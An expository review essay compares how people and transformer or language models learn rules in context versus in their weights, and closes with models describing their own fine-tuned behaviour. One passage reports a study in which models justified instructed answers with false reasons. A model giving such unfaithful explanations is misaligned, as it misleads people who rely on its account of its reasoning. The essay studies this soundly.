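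Reaching 97.4% took less memory than it might seem, because the test images followed the same frequencies as the training images, and about 28 of the 30 test trials would have shown the same picture. At the other extreme, people had seen each image only once and could hardly have memorized 150 digits.

The transformers had far more practice, training on 640,000 sequences (5,000 batches of 128) with about 16,000 different images. When all images were equally common, each would have been the query about 39 times, yet the transformers' memory for them stayed at chance. This was probably a form of blocking. The rule already gave the right answers, so there was little error left to reduce by memorizing.

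The transformers also learned the "three steps clockwise" rule in their weights and took only the digit from each new ring. The in-context test therefore doesn't show that a transformer can infer an unfamiliar rule from a prompt.

Not every network learned the rule. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also trained a plain feed-forward network and a recurrent network, each with the same number of layers and weights as the transformer. Both learned the training trials, but neither did well with new images. They note that such networks can learn in context under other conditions, so the transformer's design makes the rule easier to learn but isn't strictly necessary.

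Very few learners acquired both the rule and the memorized answers from these training sets. Only 5 of 127 people did well on both tests. The researchers then drew half of the training trials from a varied set and half from a repetitive one. With this mix, 17 of 50 people and about 31 of 50 transformers did well on both tests.

The order of the examples mattered only for people. Those who saw the varied examples first did better on the in-context test than those who saw the repetitive ones first, and equally well on the in-weights test. The benefit was clear for learning the rule, but the statistical evidence for a benefit in learning both strategies at once was weak. Transformers learned whichever strategy suited the first half of training and lost it in the second half. The paper's methods section lists the two orders the other way round, but its results, figure captions and discussion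 all describe people benefiting from early variety.

To see how people applied the rule, the researchers blurred the display and let 40 new participants uncover small parts of it with a mouse. After varied training, people usually moved to the copy of the query and then to the digit three steps on. The transformer's two layers did comparable work, but one linked every image in the ring to its digit at the same time, while people linked only the image they needed. The human sequence looks like people were following a rule step by step, but it doesn't show how they found the rule.

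### When one kind of learning suppresses the other

If success with the rule leaves little error to learn from, in-context learning and in-weight learning should generally compete. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) bases an account of human learning on this idea. Suppose a network can use its prompt to give the correct one of two labels a probability of 99%. In the logistic formula, the error signal is then 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a network that is guessing, so gradient descent changes the weights 50 times less and the network retains little for later. Russin and colleagues point to a similar trade-off in people, who remember less after a delay when they solved a task quickly with working memory.

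The account also explains why the best order of examples depends on the type of category. In an earlier experiment, people learned categories defined by one feature better when they saw all of one category and then all of the other. When both features mattered, as in a condensation task, they learned better from a mixed order. The advantages were moderate, at 0.47 and 0.33 standard deviations. Psychologists had taken this pattern as evidence for two learning systems.

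Russin and colleagues arranged 64 objects in an eight-by-eight grid and showed networks 32 of them. A network that could learn only by changing its weights did better on both kinds of category when the examples were mixed, because when the categories came in separate blocks, training on the second erased much of what it had learned about the first. The researchers then trained a network on many one-feature tasks with the categories in separate blocks, which taught it to learn such categories in context.

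When this network was given new tasks and could also change its weights, it reproduced both human effects. With one-feature categories, it answered correctly from the prompt, especially when the examples came in blocks, and its weights changed little. With two-feature categories, it made errors when answering from the prompt, which caused large changes in its weights, and it did better when the examples were mixed.

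However, the network learned better from blocks because the researchers had trained it on blocked tasks, so the match doesn't explain why people have the same advantage. Language models are a less artificial case. *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024), an earlier version of the study, tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on a task about colored animals on a map. The color determined one coordinate and the animal the other. If a blue elephant has a horizontal position of 3 and a red alligator has a vertical position of 2, a blue alligator belongs at (3, 2).

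The learner saw 9 of the 25 combinations and had to locate the other 16. In the original human experiment, 47 of 58 people succeeded when the examples came in blocks, compared with 36 of 60 when the order was mixed. Both language models placed many new combinations correctly without being trained for the task, and they also did better with blocks. They did poorly when the researchers rotated the map so that color and animal each affected both coordinates. Their in-context learning worked best when each feature had a separate effect, which is also when people find it easiest to put the pattern into a rule.

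### Logical rules

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) tested language models on harder rules in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, using a task that people had already done. The learner has to work out which objects count as "wudsy". The objects vary in size, color and shape and come in sets of one to five. For each rule, the learner labels 25 sets and sees the correct labels after each one.

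Of the 112 rules, 34 depended only on an object's own features, such as "circle or blue". The other 78 depended on the rest of the set as well, such as "the only blue object" or "same color as another object". The accuracy on the last quarter of the objects was:

| Learner | Rules about an object's own features | Rules that also depend on the set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
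| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |

The models matched or beat the human average on rules about single objects. The scores in the last column are less informative, because GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 70.9% on those rules after only 14 sets. A learner can evidently get many labels right without finding the rule.

To compare the course of learning, Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 7B on people's answers and tested it on new lists of objects. Its answers accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, more than a Bayesian model that represents logical rules explicitly did. When they fine-tuned it on correct labels instead, it was right 92.7% of the time but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation. Much of the human-like pattern therefore came from human data, as in the hybrid models of Lake and colleagues.

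The fine-tuned model's accuracy often dropped at the same objects as people's did. Earlier researchers had interpreted these drops as signs that an object had contradicted the learner's best rule so far, and Loo and colleagues suggest that the model may be going through similar hypotheses. But because the model was trained to imitate people's answers, it could instead have learned when people tend to fail. To test whether it had only learned facts about particular rules, Loo and colleagues left 20 rules out of the fine-tuning. The model predicted people's answers on those rules just as well, but these rules used the same building blocks as the others. Fine-tuning made almost no difference on two rules that used a new idea, whether an object's shape had the most or the least common color.

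### Invented languages

People often learn a language's patterns without being able to state them, so language offers a different comparison between people and models. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) ran three classic experiments with invented languages on two OpenAI models, the general-purpose gpt-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini.

In the first experiment, the learner read about nine invented nouns. Some formed their plural with "-ka" and the rest each had an ending of their own. The learner then had to supply plurals for six new nouns. The next table shows how often each learner used "-ka" for them:

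| Learner | Five regular nouns, four exceptions | Three regular nouns, six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| gpt-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

The regular nouns were also the most common ones, so "-ka" made up 75.5% of the plurals in the first language and 59.2% in the second. Adults and o3-mini stayed fairly close to these shares. Children mostly used "-ka" when the majority of nouns took it and dropped it when a minority did. Use of "-ka" by gpt-4o changed in the same direction as children's, but was much lower.

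The second experiment used short sentences in which certain marker words had to come before certain other words. People quickly learned the order of the two kinds of word but had trouble learning which markers belonged with which words. The models never accepted an ungrammatical sentence, but they rejected many grammatical ones. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the grammatical sentences, and o3-mini rejected nearly everything. People improved over the 96 test sentences, but neither model did.

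In the third experiment, the learner judged strings of letters from an artificial grammar, much like Reber's, and received feedback. Both models improved with practice and did better on the simpler grammar, as people had. Feedback may have helped, since the test phases of the other two experiments had none.

These results don't show whether in-context learning resembles human learning in general, because the same model matched people in one experiment but not in another. The samples are also smaller than they look. For the plurals, Ma and Xu ran each model 15 times per language but used only three orders of the text. They set gpt-4o to always give its most probable answer, so repeating an order added little new information.

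### How training text shapes a generalization

The experiments so far taught models something new. Language models also acquire many generalizations from ordinary text, such as that airplanes are fast. A person who knows this will apply it to red airplanes but hesitate over one with a broken engine. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, tested whether models do the same, using 199 pairs of a category and a feature. They compared how strongly a model expected the feature after different openings. A model with human-like knowledge should produce these orders:

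| Expected order for the word "fast" | Pairs in the expected order |
|---|---|
| At least about as strong after "Airplanes are" as after "Red airplanes are" | 71% in the smallest model, up to 96% in larger ones |
| Stronger after "Airplanes with strong engines are" than after "Airplanes are" | 82% in the smallest model, about 50% in the largest |
| Stronger after "Red airplanes are" than after "Airplanes with broken engines are" | 45% to 58% |
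| Stronger after "Airplanes with broken engines are" than after "Slow airplanes are" | 10% to 24% |

The models came from Pythia and OLMo 3, two families with public training data, and ranged from 14 million to 32 billion weights. Larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant details but no better at adjusting to relevant ones. Mun and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize the basic statement more strongly.

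The last row of the table should be interpreted cautiously. A model that guessed would get half of the pairs in the right order, so scores of 10% to 24% mean the models usually produced the opposite order. The measure compares "fast" with the most probable next word. An opening about broken engines makes words such as "dangerous" more probable, which may lower the score for "fast" regardless of what the model has learned about speed.

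In the public training data, the links between the kinds of statement and the models' scores were mostly too weak to rule out chance. The researchers therefore trained a 68-million-weight model from scratch on children's stories to which they added two invented facts, that "valins" are poor and "pezzdens" are fast. When the stories only repeated a fact, the model carried it over to irrelevant contexts in 90% of comparisons but strengthened it in a supporting context in only 3%. When the stories showed how the fact depended on circumstances, these figures were 35% and 62%.

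Mixing all the kinds of statement worked best overall, 4 percentage points better than repetition alone and 10 points better than exceptions alone. Presenting the statements from easy to hard was no better than shuffling them. Both findings resemble those of Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, whose transformers learned both strategies from mixed examples and gained nothing from a helpful order. The experiment used one small model and two facts, so it is only modest evidence about large models, but it suggests that repeating a rule many times is a poor way to teach a model when the rule applies.

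### Rules that models state in the same conversation

A language model may classify objects correctly without being able to state the rule that determines the labels. Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state the rule for "wudsy" objects before it labeled each new set. They translated its statements into code and checked whether the code gave the same labels as the model. For rules about single objects, the labels matched the stated rule 96.3% of the time. If the stated rules and the labels had each been right 90% of the time, with independent errors, they would have agreed only 82% of the time.

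However, the stated rules were often wrong. After all the examples, GPT-4 stated a rule equivalent to the true one in 44.1% of cases, while the Bayesian model's most probable rule was correct in 82.4%. For rules that also depended on the rest of the set, GPT-4 never stated the correct rule, and the Bayesian model's most probable rule was correct in 22.7% of cases.

A wrong rule can still give mostly correct labels. When the true rule was "circle implies blue", which includes every object except circles of other colors, GPT-4 stated "rectangle or triangle". GPT-4's rule fails only for blue circles, and it matched 93% of the labels the model had seen. Some of GPT-4's correct rules were longer than necessary. For "circle or blue", it listed blue objects, yellow objects and green circles. Read literally, that list wrongly includes yellow rectangles and triangles, so the researchers read the last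 two items as "yellow or green circle", which makes the rule correct because there were only three colors.

Loo and colleagues conclude that the simplest explanation for the 96.3% is that the rule and the labels came from a common representation. GPT-4 may instead have followed the rule it had just written, since the instructions asked for the rule first. Its accuracy was 93.4% in this experiment, compared with 98.7% when it only labeled the objects, which suggests that stating a rule may have changed how it classified them. If so, the rule describes how GPT-4 classified objects after writing it, but not necessarily how it would have classified them otherwise.

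In either case, GPT-4 produced something close to an explicit hypothesis. It wrote a candidate rule, applied it to new objects, saw the correct labels and could then write a different rule. Its training by gradient descent had involved no such procedure. Nobody knows how people would compare, because the original researchers did not analyze participants' descriptions of their rules. They reported only that the descriptions were usually much less specific than the rules people seemed to be using.

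Ma and Xu asked the models for explanations after the test instead of before it. In the plural experiment, o3-mini named "-ka" as the regular ending in 10 of 15 runs with the more regular language and 7 of 15 with the language that had more exceptions. In the latter language, o3-mini also tended to use the ending more in the runs where it identified it. GPT-4o's explanations mentioned some regular pattern in 6 runs with the more regular language and 2 with the other, but never correctly identified the ending.

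In many runs of the experiment with marker words, o3-mini wrote that it had no general rule and had compared each sentence with the examples. That fits its rejection of almost every new sentence. But its answers were still in the conversation when the researchers asked about them, so it could have described their pattern without any access to how it had produced them. People can do the same when they explain a choice after making it.

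A model can also give a plausible but false explanation for its answer. Loo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and others, which found that models could justify whatever answer their instructions told them to choose. The instructions caused the answer, but the models gave a different reason. A convincing test of a stated rule would therefore change the feature the rule mentions and check whether the answer changes too, preferably in a separate conversation where the model has not written the rule down.

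### Describing what fine-tuning has taught

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of separate examples, each with one input and one output of a hidden function, and then asks it to define the function. The examples are no longer in its context, so it cannot find the pattern by rereading them, and no single example contains the answer. To define the function, the model has to draw on the combined effect of many small changes to its weights.

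In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested this ability, which they call inductive out-of-context reasoning, with five tasks from different domains. The information the models had to infer was spread over the training data and missing from the prompt. Fine-tuned models could state this information directly and use it to answer other kinds of question, without first writing out candidate rules or other intermediate steps. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

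The method even worked in some cases where the same models failed to learn from examples in a prompt. This is surprising if in-context learning is more flexible than in-weights learning. It means gradient descent can store a regularity that the training data never stated, in a form the model can express in words.

Models can also describe their own trained behavior. The best-known work on this is *Tell me about yourself* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarizes it as showing that models can infer the behavior they are being trained to display and describe it when asked. *Out-of-Context Abduction* also discusses evidence that models learn how reliable a source is. After training on examples that agreed with one source and contradicted another, models absorbed more of what the first source stated.

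None of this shows that a model tests hypotheses about itself during fine-tuning. Gradient descent may strengthen one internal signal that affects both what the model does and how it describes itself, much as a single signal seems to pass on a preference for an animal in subliminal learning. The description would then be accurate even though the model never observed its own behavior or considered an alternative. Treutlein and colleagues leave open how models represent the hidden information. To find out, researchers would have to locate the signal, change it, and check whether the behavior and the description change together.
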